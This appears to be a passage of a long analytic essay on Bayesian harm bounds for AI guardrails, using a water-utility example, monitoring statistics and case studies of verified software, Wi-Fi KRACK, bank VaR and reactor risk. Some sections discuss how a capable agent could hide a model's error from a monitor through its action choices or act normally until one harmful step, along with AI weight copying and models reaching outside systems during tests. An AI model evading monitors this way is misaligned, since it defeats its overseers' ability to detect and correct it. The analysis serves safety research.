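A backup controller is a good answer where a safe state exists and engineers know how to reach it, but it relies on assumptions too. If corrosion has weakened the main so much that it bursts at 8 bar, the controller will classify the pressure as recoverable right up to the burst. Some harms also have no fallback. For example, Bengio and colleagues mention in their 2026 paper that an AI system could copy its weights to an external server, and no backup controller could retrieve those copies.

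### A test of realizability

The company can use a pressure limit to detect a danger it already knows about. To check whether its theories are wrong, it can use Ville's inequality, which also keeps the true theory in the cautious set.

Suppose the company claims that the true theory is on its list with a prior weight of at least w. The probability that the mixture, the posterior-weighted average of the theories' forecasts, gives to a whole record of observations is a sum with one term per theory, namely the theory's prior weight times the probability it gave to the record. One of these terms belongs to the true theory and none is negative, so

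probability of the record under the mixture ≥ w × true probability of the record.

A rival forecaster competing with the mixture can learn from past data but must state its probabilities before each observation. The rival's probability for the record so far, divided by the true probability, is a ratio that starts at 1 and never rises on average, because the true probability cancels as in the proof of the harm bound. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 1/ε is at most ε. The mixture gives the record at least w times its true probability, so the rival's probability can reach 1/(εw) times the mixture's only if it is at least 1/ε times the true probability. The chance that this ever happens is therefore also at most ε.

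If w is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and ε is 0.01, the factor is about 10⁸. If a rival beats the mixture by that much, either the company's claim is false or an event with a probability of at most 1 percent has happened. The company can check the score every day without increasing the chance of a false alarm.

The rival must make its forecasts in advance, because anyone can claim afterwards to have expected what happened. The company can test a thousand rivals at once by averaging them, since the average is itself a rival. If only one of them forecasts well, it would then have to beat the model being tested by a factor of up to 10¹¹ instead of 10⁸.

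How long this takes depends on how badly the mixture predicts. Suppose the rival gains 0.1 nats per observation on average.

| Claimed prior weight of the true theory | Factor needed | Typical number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 200 | 53 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | about 10⁸ | 185 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | about 10³² | 740 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 10³⁰¹² | 69,000 |

At one observation a day, the last row comes to 190 years. A longer list is more likely to include the truth, but if it doesn't, the company will take longer to find out.

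The cautious bound needs more than the claim that the true theory's weight is above zero, because choosing α means relying on a particular number. The test can refute that number. No data can refute the claim that the weight is above zero, because a defender of a refuted list can always reply that the weight is smaller, say 2⁻⁴⁰, which raises the factor to about 10¹⁴.

However, the test can't confirm the assumption. If the list passes, this shows only that none of the rivals did much better, and a false theory may have predicted everything so far as well as the true one would have. The 2026 paper's search for dangerous predictors has the same limitation.

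### How well monitors detect a wrong model

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for models that give ranges of probabilities, like those Ammann favours. The monitor works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the model, making only bets with no expected gain under any probability the model allows. It raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent.

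In the main example, an agent walks along a row of cells. According to the model, each step goes the intended way with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent slips the other way. The model leaves out a wind blowing to the right, so the real probability is 0.95 for steps to the right and 0.55 for steps to the left. While the agent heads right, the monitor can bet on each step, multiplying its wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip. This bet is fair because even a success rate of 0.85 gives an average multiplier of 0.995. At the real rate of 0.95, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 67 steps.

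A monitor without information about the wind has to learn how to bet. Kurečka and colleagues compared several such monitors on a row of 13 cells, where the agent chose left 90 percent of the time.

| What the monitor uses | Average steps to the alarm |
|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the wind | 130 |
| The agent's position before and after each step | 350 |
| Only how probable the model considered each outcome | 1,200 |
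| Separate estimates for every cell and direction | 2,100 |

When the agent chose left and right equally often, the monitor in the third row could not detect the wind. The wind made slips rarer in one direction and more common in the other, so the overall slip rate was still 25 percent, as the model predicted.

The full experiments covered 925 combinations of environment, error and model. Kurečka and colleagues counted the runs in which a monitor with access to the truth raised an alarm. Their new monitor missed 5.0 percent of these runs, while the two older designs missed 15.8 and 21.5 percent. These are good results, but the researchers had introduced the errors themselves. In the grid environments, the new monitor caught nearly twice as many runs when it could use the agent's coordinates. So it works best when its designers know roughly where to look for an error, which is hard if nobody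 has thought of it.

Similar tests exist for deployed machine learning systems. *WATCH* (2025) helps distinguish extreme changes in a system's inputs from changes in how outcomes depend on the inputs. If demand for water rises because the summer is unusually hot, the company's theories may still be right, though nobody has tested them at such temperatures. If demand rises at the same temperature as before, the theories are probably missing something.

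Another common method ranks each new observation among all earlier ones and raises an alarm if too many are extreme. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a weakness. Suppose a large factory opens overnight. The first days of high demand look extreme, but they then join the earlier days used for comparison, so later days look normal and the evidence of a change gets weaker. Comparing every new day with a fixed set of old ones avoids this, as long as the test accounts for the set being only a sample.

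### Situations nobody has met

In the earlier example of the new pump, the bound fell to 0.0001 after about a year, although the true risk was 0.20. The company probably could not have noticed in time. Even with a rival that correctly set the chance of an early peak at 60 percent, and at the easiest factor, 200, refuting the list would typically take about fifteen years of daily records. If theory A had been exactly right about the peaks, no number of records would have refuted the list.

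Once the company uses the pump, evidence can come quickly. A rival that accounts for the risk assigns a burst a probability of 0.2, while the mixture assigns it about 0.0001, so the first burst multiplies the rival's lead by about 2,000. That is enough to refute a list of two equally weighted theories, but far too little to refute a list with a w of 2⁻²⁰.

The company could instead test the bound directly, without any claim about w, by tracking a hypothetical bet on a burst. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1,000 after each use in which the main bursts and by 0.9 after each use in which it doesn't. If the risk is at most 0.0001 per use, the bet is fair, because the stake is not expected to grow. If the company raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100, one burst in the first twenty uses is enough to trigger it. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, plus the δ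 that the company already accepts for the bound.

But the alarm comes only after the main bursts. If the main runs under a field, the company can then repair it, discard the bound and ask engineers what was missing from the theories. If it runs under a hospital, people may already have died. Likewise, the agent in the exploding bandit had no later decision in which to use what it learned from the explosion.

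Monitoring can prevent an irreversible harm only if the first warning sign leaves enough time for the monitor to detect the problem and the backup to act before the point of no return. Suppose every theory on the list predicts that 10 percent of weekly inspections will find a leak, but half of the inspections find one. A good rival refutes the list after about 10 weeks if the factor is 200, and after about 36 weeks if it is 10⁸. If the main leaks for six months before it bursts, only the test with a factor of 200 is in time. Neither test helps if a contractor's digger breaks the main without warning.

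### Agents that look for errors

So far the agent has chosen its actions without exploiting the model's mistakes, but it might learn to exploit them. Bengio and colleagues leave this problem open in their 2024 paper. An agent could do this without malice. Suppose it earns more by pumping more water, and the guardrail underestimates the risk of one action in 10,000. An agent choosing at random would rarely take that action, but one that looks for the most profitable action the guardrail allows might choose it immediately.

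The limit on false alarms still holds, because the forecasts take each action as given. But the chance of detecting a wrong model can fall sharply, because the agent's choices determine what the monitor observes. In the windy row of cells, an agent hid the wind from one monitor by going left and right equally often. That was a coincidence, but a capable agent that knew how a monitor worked could do the same on purpose. It could also behave normally until the one action that causes harm.

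Checking whether the system will remain recoverable is a better defence here, because the check concerns the action the agent is about to take. The agent could still look for errors in the check, but it would have fewer places to look if the check relied on a small model.

### When the record of harm is wrong

Monitors also depend on the records of harm. As long as the log records harm accurately, a theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts only what the log shows will predict the same entries, so no amount of data changes the odds between them.

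Suppose a flow sensor logs bursts, and the agent proposes to raise the pressure while the sensor is off. Under the theory about harm, the chance of a burst is 20 percent. Under the theory about the log, there is almost no chance of harm, because the log will show nothing. If both theories are in the cautious set, the bound is 20 percent and the guardrail rejects the action. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the set until the log first fails. If the theory about harm also counts tampering with the log as harmful, the system can avoid ever tampering with it.

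This is an advantage over relying on whichever theory has the most weight, but it lasts only until the first failure, which may be an accident. Suppose the sensor's battery dies and the main then bursts, so the log shows nothing. The theory about harm gave a 99.9 percent chance that the log would show a burst, while the theory about the log takes the dead battery into account and predicted no entry. The missed burst multiplies the odds in favour of the theory about the log by about 1,000. If the two theories started with equal weights and α is 0.01, the theory about harm leaves the cautious set, and the guardrail may then allow any harm that the log won't show.

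The realizability test would not raise an alarm either. The theory about the log is on the list and predicts the data very well, so no rival can beat the mixture by much. To discover the error, somebody has to compare the log with something else, such as an inspector's findings or residents' reports. The sensor and the residents could both miss the same burst, but this is less likely if they fail for different reasons.

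### How much of the circularity objection survives

If the harm is reversible and reliably recorded, the company can rely on the bound without first establishing that the true theory is among the hypotheses, which the circularity objection assumes is necessary. It can adopt its theories provisionally and discard them when a monitor shows that they are wrong. It has to know that it can tolerate the failures that happen before the alarm and that its backup works, but it can know both without a true theory of the main.

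For irreversible harms, most of the objection still holds. The company needs a good reason to trust the bound before the first dangerous action, and success on past data doesn't provide one for a new kind of action. Monitoring and fallback can reduce what the company has to know in advance, but it still needs to know which states are recoverable and, if it relies on warning signs, how early they appear. Engineers can often work this out for a water main. For an AI system that might manipulate people or copy itself to another server, they would need to know which of its outputs could start something nobody can reverse, and finding that out is a large part of the original safety problem.

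## How conditional guarantees have fared in other fields

Programmers, cryptographers, banks and nuclear engineers have relied on conditional guarantees for decades. Their experience tests the claim that written assumptions reduce risk because other people can check them. If the claim is right, the guarantees should hold when their assumptions are true, and people should find failures sooner because they know which assumptions to check.

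### Verified software

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. It handles most of the C programming language and comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves what the code does. The proof assumes that its formal descriptions of C and the processor are right. When researchers first tested CompCert heavily, the proof did not cover the front end, the part that first reads the code.

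*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so the researchers compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. A compiler that disagreed with the others was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

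Six of CompCert's mistranslation bugs were in its unproved front end, and two more came from its formal description of the PowerPC processor. In one front-end bug, the compiled code treated −1 as greater than a number that could only be 0 or 1, because CompCert did not use the signed comparison that C requires. In one PowerPC bug, CompCert put −44,432 in an instruction that has room only for a 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768. The formal description omitted this limit because CompCert's developers assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject out-of-range numbers, as it did in this case.

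Using the testing tool Csmith, Yang and colleagues found no mistranslations in the proved middle part of the CompCert compiler, the part that rearranges programs to make them faster. Csmith mainly targets this part of a compiler, and it found bugs there in all the others they tested. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the front end, partly in response to the bug reports, about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no further mistranslations. Csmith's tests left some things out, such as text strings and fractional numbers, but the results are good evidence that the proof worked. The written assumptions also helped, because the developer could turn some of them into theorems.

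*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In these systems, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent when messages get lost or a server crashes. Such protocols are known to be hard to program correctly. The researchers read the code and tested the systems for more than eight months, and they found 16 bugs.

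| Location | Bugs | Example | What the developers had relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk | 11 | Chapar applied an old update a second time after the network duplicated a message | The network delivers every message exactly once |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet still passed verification after the researchers disabled its protection against repeated requests | The specification covers what users need |
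| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed | A failed check never looks like a successful one |
| Proved protocols | 0 | | |

Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A user could therefore see a reply without the message it answered, which Chapar was supposed to prevent. The developers responded, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the stated communication properties hold. The connecting code violated that assumption. Because the assumption was written down, an outsider could find the error by comparing it with the code, as Fonseca and colleagues did.

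Verdi had a bug that nobody could find by comparing the code with a list of assumptions. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of a type of working memory while listing the requests the other had missed, and crashed. Each new leader could then crash in the same way until no servers were left. The program that made the list was generated from code proved to produce the right list, but the proof did not cover how much memory it would use.

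IronFleet's developers and Fonseca and colleagues disagreed about what the guarantee was. If a request to withdraw money reaches a server twice, most people would want it carried out only once. IronFleet did this, but its specification did not require it. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to turn the protection off, the program still passed verification. The developers said they had known about the gap, and that the consistency property they had proved, as they understood it, did not include protection against repeats. They added a comment to the code to explain this. Fonseca and colleagues still count the gap as a bug because applications generally expect the protection, though they admit it wasn't obvious to them at first.

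Two of the tool bugs in IronFleet together caused its build tool to approve any program, even one containing a plainly false claim. The prover could not start because it was built for 64-bit computers but packaged with 32-bit libraries. The build tool read only the first message it received and missed a second one reporting that the prover had crashed. People who want to rely on a proof without trusting its makers also need to confirm that the checker ran.

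The zero in the last row is still evidence in favour of verification. The researchers found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, with at least one in each. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger, do far more and have many more users. But they had searched the verified systems specifically for protocol bugs and found none. They attribute this to redundancy, since a proved component can violate its specification only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the tools have a matching fault that hides it.

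The bugs were also concentrated in the connecting code, the specifications and the auxiliary tools. These typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on, which included whole operating systems. The researchers built tests for these parts alone, and the tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. That figure likely overstates how well the tests would catch other bugs, because the researchers designed them after finding these 16. Still, without the proofs they would not have known which few hundred lines to test.

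### A security proof that remained true

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, the device that runs the network. In this handshake, each side confirms that the other knows the password, and they agree on a fresh encryption key. He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005) formally proved the correctness of the security protocol that includes the handshake. They report that their proof holds for a variety of ways of recovering from failures. When Vanhoef (2017) presented his attack, he pointed out that the encryption method that uses the key also had a security proof.

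In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker within range could use a method known as KRACK to read traffic on practically any modern protected Wi-Fi network.

1. The phone receives the third message of the handshake, installs the new key and sends the fourth message.
2. The attacker stops the fourth message from arriving, so the access point sends the third one again.
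3. The phone installs the same key again and resets its packet counter to the starting value.
4. The phone then encrypts new packets with counter values that it has already used with this key.

The key and the counter value together determine a stream of random-looking bits, which the phone combines with the packet to hide its contents. If two packets share a stream, an attacker who knows what one contains can work out the stream and read the other. The attacker can usually guess a packet's contents easily, because many packets are predictable. Reinstallation can happen without an attacker if background noise wipes out the fourth message.

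None of this contradicts the proofs, because the key stayed secret and the attacker could not impersonate either side during the handshake. But the proofs did not model when the phone installs the key, so they did not rule out installing it twice. The encryption method is secure only if the phone never uses the same counter value twice with one key, and no one had proved that the handshake would ensure this. One researcher discussing guaranteed safe AI wanted a separate guarantee for every connection between modules, which is the kind of guarantee that was missing here.

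Nobody published the problem until twelve years after the 2005 proof. Vanhoef found it while rereading one operating system's code as he finished another paper, not by checking a list of assumptions. He noticed the instruction that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. In principle, anyone who read the proofs could have noticed that they omitted installation, but readers have no particular reason to look for what a proof leaves out.

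Manufacturers could repair their devices without replacing the handshake. A year later, *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) reported that an attacker could still reinstall one type of key by combining the handshake with messages from Wi-Fi's sleep mode. The paper concluded that preventing reinstallation was harder than expected and called for formal models of the Wi-Fi standard. Other researchers then built a model that covered the handshake, the sleep mode and the encryption together, and allowed the attacker to exploit repeated counter values. The model reproduced the attacks when it included no countermeasures, and the researchers proved that with certain countermeasures the keys stay secret and the handshake still confirms who is taking part.

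Defenders of explicit models can fairly cite the larger Wi-Fi model as a success, since it tests combinations of features that people had previously checked separately. But the researchers knew what to add because someone had already broken the system. Wi-Fi users could install an update after the flaw came to light, but a later fix would not help people already harmed by an irreversible action.

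### Banks' value at risk

A bank's value at risk, or VaR, is closer to the Bayesian bound than the compiler and handshake guarantees are, because it concerns a probability rather than whether something can happen at all. A one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99 percent level means the bank should lose more than $10 million on at most one trading day in 100. The bank calculates VaR from a model of how market prices move, and the figure is right only if the markets keep behaving as the model describes.

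From the late 1990s, regulators let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they had to hold against market losses. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* (1996) describes how supervisors would check these models against actual trading results from the most recent 250 trading days, about a year. A bank passed if its losses exceeded the model's value-at-risk (VaR) figure on no more than four days. If they did so on five to nine days, supervisors examined the bank more closely, and at ten or more they presumed its model was faulty. The capital requirement was normally three times a VaR figure, and could rise to four times for a bank that failed.

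The water company might use this kind of monitor to test its harm bound, and both have the same difficulty with small samples. If losses exceed VaR on 1 percent of days, independently of one another, an accurate model has an 11 percent chance of producing five or more such days in a year. If the real rate is 2 percent, twice what the bank claims, the model still has a 44 percent chance of passing.

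*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) compared the value-at-risk (VaR) figures of several large banks with their trading results. Before the financial crisis, the figures were highly conservative: losses exceeded them less often than they should have. During the crisis, losses exceeded them far too often, and these losses came in clusters. The published version, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), adds that the figures were too conservative again after the crisis.

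Such a model can look accurate on average. Suppose a bank's losses never exceed VaR in four calm years and then exceed it on 12 days in the fifth. That is 12 of 1,250 trading days, just under the promised 1 percent, but the rate in the fifth year is nearly 5 percent. The bank would have passed the test four times before failing it, and its capital requirement would have gone up only after the losses. VaR also doesn't limit the size of those losses. The count would be the same whether the bank lost $11 million or $500 million on a bad day.

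A better assumption would have helped. O'Brien and Szerszen also calculated what VaR would have been under other models, fitted to the banks' own trading revenues. The most accurate in the crisis were GARCH models, in which the expected size of tomorrow's price movements rises after large movements today. Losses exceeded the GARCH figures less often than they exceeded the banks' own figures, and the days when they did so were not clustered. GARCH models also give a conditional bound, but it depends on a weaker assumption about market stability. The researchers already knew about the crisis when they chose the models, so the comparison benefits from hindsight.

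The banks also had a reason to choose convenient assumptions. A lower VaR meant a lower capital requirement, which was worth most to a bank short of capital. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2016) found that when a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its reported VaR substantially more often in the following quarter. The effect was especially large when the whole financial system was at risk. They conclude that banks' own risk figures become least informative "precisely when they matter the most". To show that the incentive was part of the cause, they used a point in the Basel rules at which the expected benefit of under-reporting jumps.

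Everyone involved knew that value at risk (VaR) depended on how markets behaved, and supervisors had a formal test for the models. Writing down the assumptions was valuable because researchers could then measure how wrong the models were and compare them with better ones. But banks still relied on the figures in the crisis. An AI developer whose product earns money only when the guardrail allows it to act would have a similar incentive to choose a prior that keeps the estimated risk low. Publishing the prior would help only if someone without that incentive could judge it.

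### Estimates of reactor meltdowns

Nuclear engineers calculate how often a reactor's core is likely to melt. They list events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, then trace which safety systems would have to fail for the core to melt and multiply the probabilities. The result is an estimate rather than a proved bound. It depends on the list being complete enough and on the engineers recognising failures that share a cause.

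The best-known early assessment is the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which Norman Rasmussen led for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the spring of 2011, the world's commercial power reactors had accumulated about 14,500 years of operation. At that rate, one would expect 0.7 meltdowns. Instead there were major accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down.

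If the rate of 1 in 20,000 had applied to all these reactors and accidents were independent, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4 percent. But the study analysed American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. The United States had one such accident in fewer than 4,000 reactor-years. Even if the estimate was right, the chance of at least one was up to 18 percent. So the worldwide record is good evidence against applying the figure everywhere, but we can't tell from the American record whether it was right for American plants. For harms this rare, decades of operation may not be enough to test a bound.

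The result also depends on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. The tsunami was far higher than the plant was designed to withstand, and it flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment of several reactors at once, so the failures were not independent. The water company would wrongly assume independence if it multiplied the failure rates of two pressure sensors powered by one cable.

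Publishing the calculation let other people criticise it. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty, but couldn't determine whether the estimate was too high or too low. The study had also identified small leaks and operator errors as important sources of risk, but this didn't help the operators at Three Mile Island, whose training had not prepared them for such an accident. When a valve stuck open there a few months after the review, they misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

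### What the record can and cannot show

In all these cases, the failures were in the assumptions or in something the guarantee did not cover. For the machine-checked proofs, this is partly a matter of logic, because a valid proof with true assumptions has a true conclusion. Finding bugs in the assumptions or outside the guarantee is therefore no evidence that the assumptions were unusually weak. It is more informative that the proved parts of CompCert and the distributed systems had no detectable bugs of the types common in similar software.

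The defenders' case depends on whether people could find and test the assumptions. Chapar's network assumption was written down, and outsiders who compared it with the code could see that it was false. No list of assumptions covered Verdi's memory use or the second installation of the Wi-Fi key, so auditing a list would not have revealed them. Even a well-known assumption needs to be tested. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests that the testers had presumed to be isolated without checking.

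Software guarantees have an encouraging record when their boundary is narrow, as in a proof about the few hundred lines of code that operate a relief valve. Engineers can list the program's inputs and outputs and test those connections. A Bayesian bound over an open-ended world has no such boundary. Its main assumption is that some theory describes everything relevant to the harm, which is closer to a bank's assumption that its risk model describes the markets. Banks' value-at-risk (VaR) models have a less encouraging record, because they passed their tests in calm years and failed together in a crisis.

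But all of these are published cases, and researchers and journalists have more reason to write about a guarantee that failed than about one that held. Suppose 1,000 systems have conditional guarantees and the assumptions fail in 20 of them. If people write about 15 of the failures and five of the successes, three quarters of the published cases are failures, although the true failure rate is 2 percent. The bias can also go the other way, because researchers choose systems they expect to be able to verify, a prototype with few users may never meet the conditions that would expose its bugs, and companies have little reason to publicise their own mistakes.

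These cases also lack a proper control group. Measuring how much a proof reduces risk would ideally involve several teams building the same pump controller, some with proofs and some spending the same money on testing, and then comparing the failures. The compiler study comes closest, because Yang and colleagues tested all the compilers on the same type of random programs. But CompCert also differed from the others in what it was designed to do and who wrote it, and developers willing to prove a compiler correct are probably unusually careful. Still, the lack of bugs in the proved part is hard to explain by care alone, given how many the other compilers had there. The cases support the claim that proofs can remove certain errors, but they don't show how often the assumptions behind a guarantee are false.

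## How doubt about the assumptions changes the decision

To decide whether to let its agent run the pumps, the water company needs to know the total risk. That depends on the bound, the chance that the bound's assumptions are wrong, and how dangerous the pumps would be in that case.

### From a conditional bound to a total risk

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The total is

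probability of harm = (probability if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (probability if it is unsound × chance that it is unsound).

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is unsound. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Doubt about an argument could in principle also lower an estimate, but this one could fall by at most one in a billion. If the report's figure had been 10 percent, the same doubt would hardly change it.

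Their main example is particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven would create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, based on the similar collisions that cosmic rays cause in space and the rate at which stars explode. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, over a million times the physicists' upper limit on the risk.

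Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and got an even lower estimate of the risk, less than one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate estimate of the harm if the argument is unsound.

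Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster given an unsound argument would have to be below 0.15 percent. They think nobody should assume such a low value without a substantial argument for it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on the LHC's safety analysis spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If that figure is right given a sound argument, practically all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

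### The numbers for a guardrail

The Bayesian bound needs one more term. Even if all its assumptions hold, misleading data can push the true theory out of the cautious set, with a probability of at most δ. Let b be the bound, q the chance that the assumptions fail, r the risk of harm if they do, and s the risk if they hold but the data mislead the guardrail. Then

total risk ≤ (1 − q) × (b + δ × s) + q × r.

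Suppose that without a guardrail the agent has a 0.02 chance of bursting the main this year. The company installs one and, after adding up the risks of all the agent's actions, has a bound of 0.0001 for the year. If δ is 0.05 and s is no higher than the original 0.02, the term δ × s is at most 0.001, which is ten times the bound. If nothing is known about s, it could be as high as 1, and δ would have to be at most 0.0001 to keep this term within the bound. The company would then need a far smaller α, and its guardrail would reject more actions.

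Leaving δ aside, suppose the assumptions have a 0.1 chance of failing.

| Risk if the assumptions fail | Total with a bound of 0.0001 | Total with a bound of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, as without a guardrail | 0.0021 | 0.0020 |
| 0.2, because the company takes more chances | 0.0201 | 0.0200 |

In the top row, the guardrail cuts the risk almost tenfold, even though the company seriously doubts the guardrail's assumptions. This supports the defenders' claim that a guarantee can be useful without being certain. In the bottom row, the risk is as high as it was without the guardrail. This could happen if the company trusted the guardrail enough to cancel inspections or to let the agent control the main under the hospital. The company may get more water for the same risk.

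Making the bound a hundred times tighter barely changes the total in either row. In the top row, it lowers the total by about 4 percent, while halving the chance that the assumptions fail would lower it by nearly half.

The gain disappears when the risk under failure reaches about 0.199, roughly ten times its original value. If the assumptions had less than about a 2 percent chance of failing, bolder behavior could never cancel the gain, because the risk under failure can't exceed 1.

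The top row also rests on the optimistic assumption that the unguarded risk is 0.02 whether or not the theories are right. The hazards missing from a list may be the worst ones. Suppose the unguarded risk is 0.1 if the assumptions fail and about 0.011 if they hold, which still averages 0.02. The total risk with the guardrail is then about 0.0101, so the guardrail only halves the risk, even if nobody acts more boldly. However, a guardrail with a missing theory may still block many dangerous actions, which would make the risk lower than the unguarded level when the assumptions fail.

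### Where the 0.1 could come from

The posterior can't give the probability that the assumptions fail. Updating the weight of "none of these theories" requires the probability of the data if none of them is true, and nobody can calculate that without specifying what is true instead.

Ord and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar arguments have failed. Journals in one large medical database retract about 6 papers in 100,000, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the rate of flawed arguments is probably higher. These rates are a reason to distrust anyone who claims a one in a million chance of being wrong. The water company can't use them to decide whether its figure should be 0.01 or 0.3, because medical papers are a poor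 comparison for theories of a water main.

It can help to ask separately, as Ord and colleagues do, whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. A machine-checked proof can almost eliminate errors in the calculations. But if the model has a 10 percent chance of leaving out something important, the total doubt remains about 10 percent. For example, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, an omission that checking their arithmetic would not have revealed.

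The remaining option is expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the warnings before the *Challenger* disaster, argues that risk managers commonly have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice. This is true, but experts can disagree widely. If one expert puts the probability at 0.01 and another at 0.5, the water company's total risk is either 0.0003 or 0.01, and there is no agreed way to decide between them.

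The company can also ask how much doubt it could tolerate. If it wants a total risk below 0.001 and the risk is 0.02 when the assumptions fail, the chance that they fail has to be below about 4.5 percent. Experts who can't agree on that chance may still agree on whether they are confident it is below the threshold. If they aren't, the company should work on the assumptions or on limiting the damage before tightening the bound.

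Ord and colleagues argue that taking unlisted dangers seriously would not forbid every action. Dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world, but they see no plausible way for it to do so. Not dropping it therefore seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. The possibilities don't cancel out for an agent that controls the pumps, because it could do harm in many known ways.

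### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear plants, also have to work with incomplete beliefs. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for this purpose. The assessor states only beliefs supported by strong evidence. The method then updates every prior that agrees with those beliefs on the test results and reports the worst answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general formula for the worst-case probability that software will handle its future tasks without failing.

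Suppose a separate program has to stop the pump whenever the pressure gets too high. An assessor is 90 percent sure that the program fails on at most 1 in 10,000 of these occasions, and has no opinion about how often it fails if that assumption is false. Before any tests, the worst prior puts the remaining 10 percent on a program that always fails. The chance of failure on the next occasion is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.1. This is the same calculation as before, with the risk if the assumption is false set to 1, the highest possible value.

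One successful test is enough to rule out a program that always fails. After many successes, the worst prior puts the 10 percent on a failure rate low enough to have plausibly escaped notice, which is about 1 in 900 after 1,000 tests. Salako and Muhammad's formula gives these results:

| Tests without a failure | Worst-case chance of failure on the next occasion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.0005 |
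| 1,000 | 0.00014 |
| 10,000 | 0.000104 |

The assessor started with 10 percent doubt and didn't have to say what form the failure might take, yet 1,000 clean tests are enough to justify a figure close to 1 in 10,000. More tests can't bring the figure below 1 in 10,000, because the assessor's stated belief allows the failure rate to be exactly that.

However, the method still relies on the assessor's judgement for the 90 percent. It is also conservative only for a particular claim. Salako and Muhammad stress that the worst prior changes with the claim, the observations and the statistical model, so an assessor can't use one cautious prior for everything.

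The calculation also assumes that the program has the same chance of failing on every occasion, independently of the others. Suppose it fails only when a certain valve is closed, and the valve stays open for months at a time. A thousand tests during those months provide little more evidence than one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to "seriously misplaced confidence". Assessors can use a more general model that allows for correlation, but then they must assume that model is adequate.

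Conservative Bayesian inference is therefore better at measuring doubt about a number within a model than doubt about the model itself. If someone starts selling a device that feeds false readings to the pressure sensor, the earlier tests no longer describe the conditions of use. The method also requires tests whose failures people can survive. When nobody can test for a disaster, the first row of the table still applies to the company, and a 10 percent doubt means a worst-case risk of about 10 percent.

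### Legal bounds and safety cases

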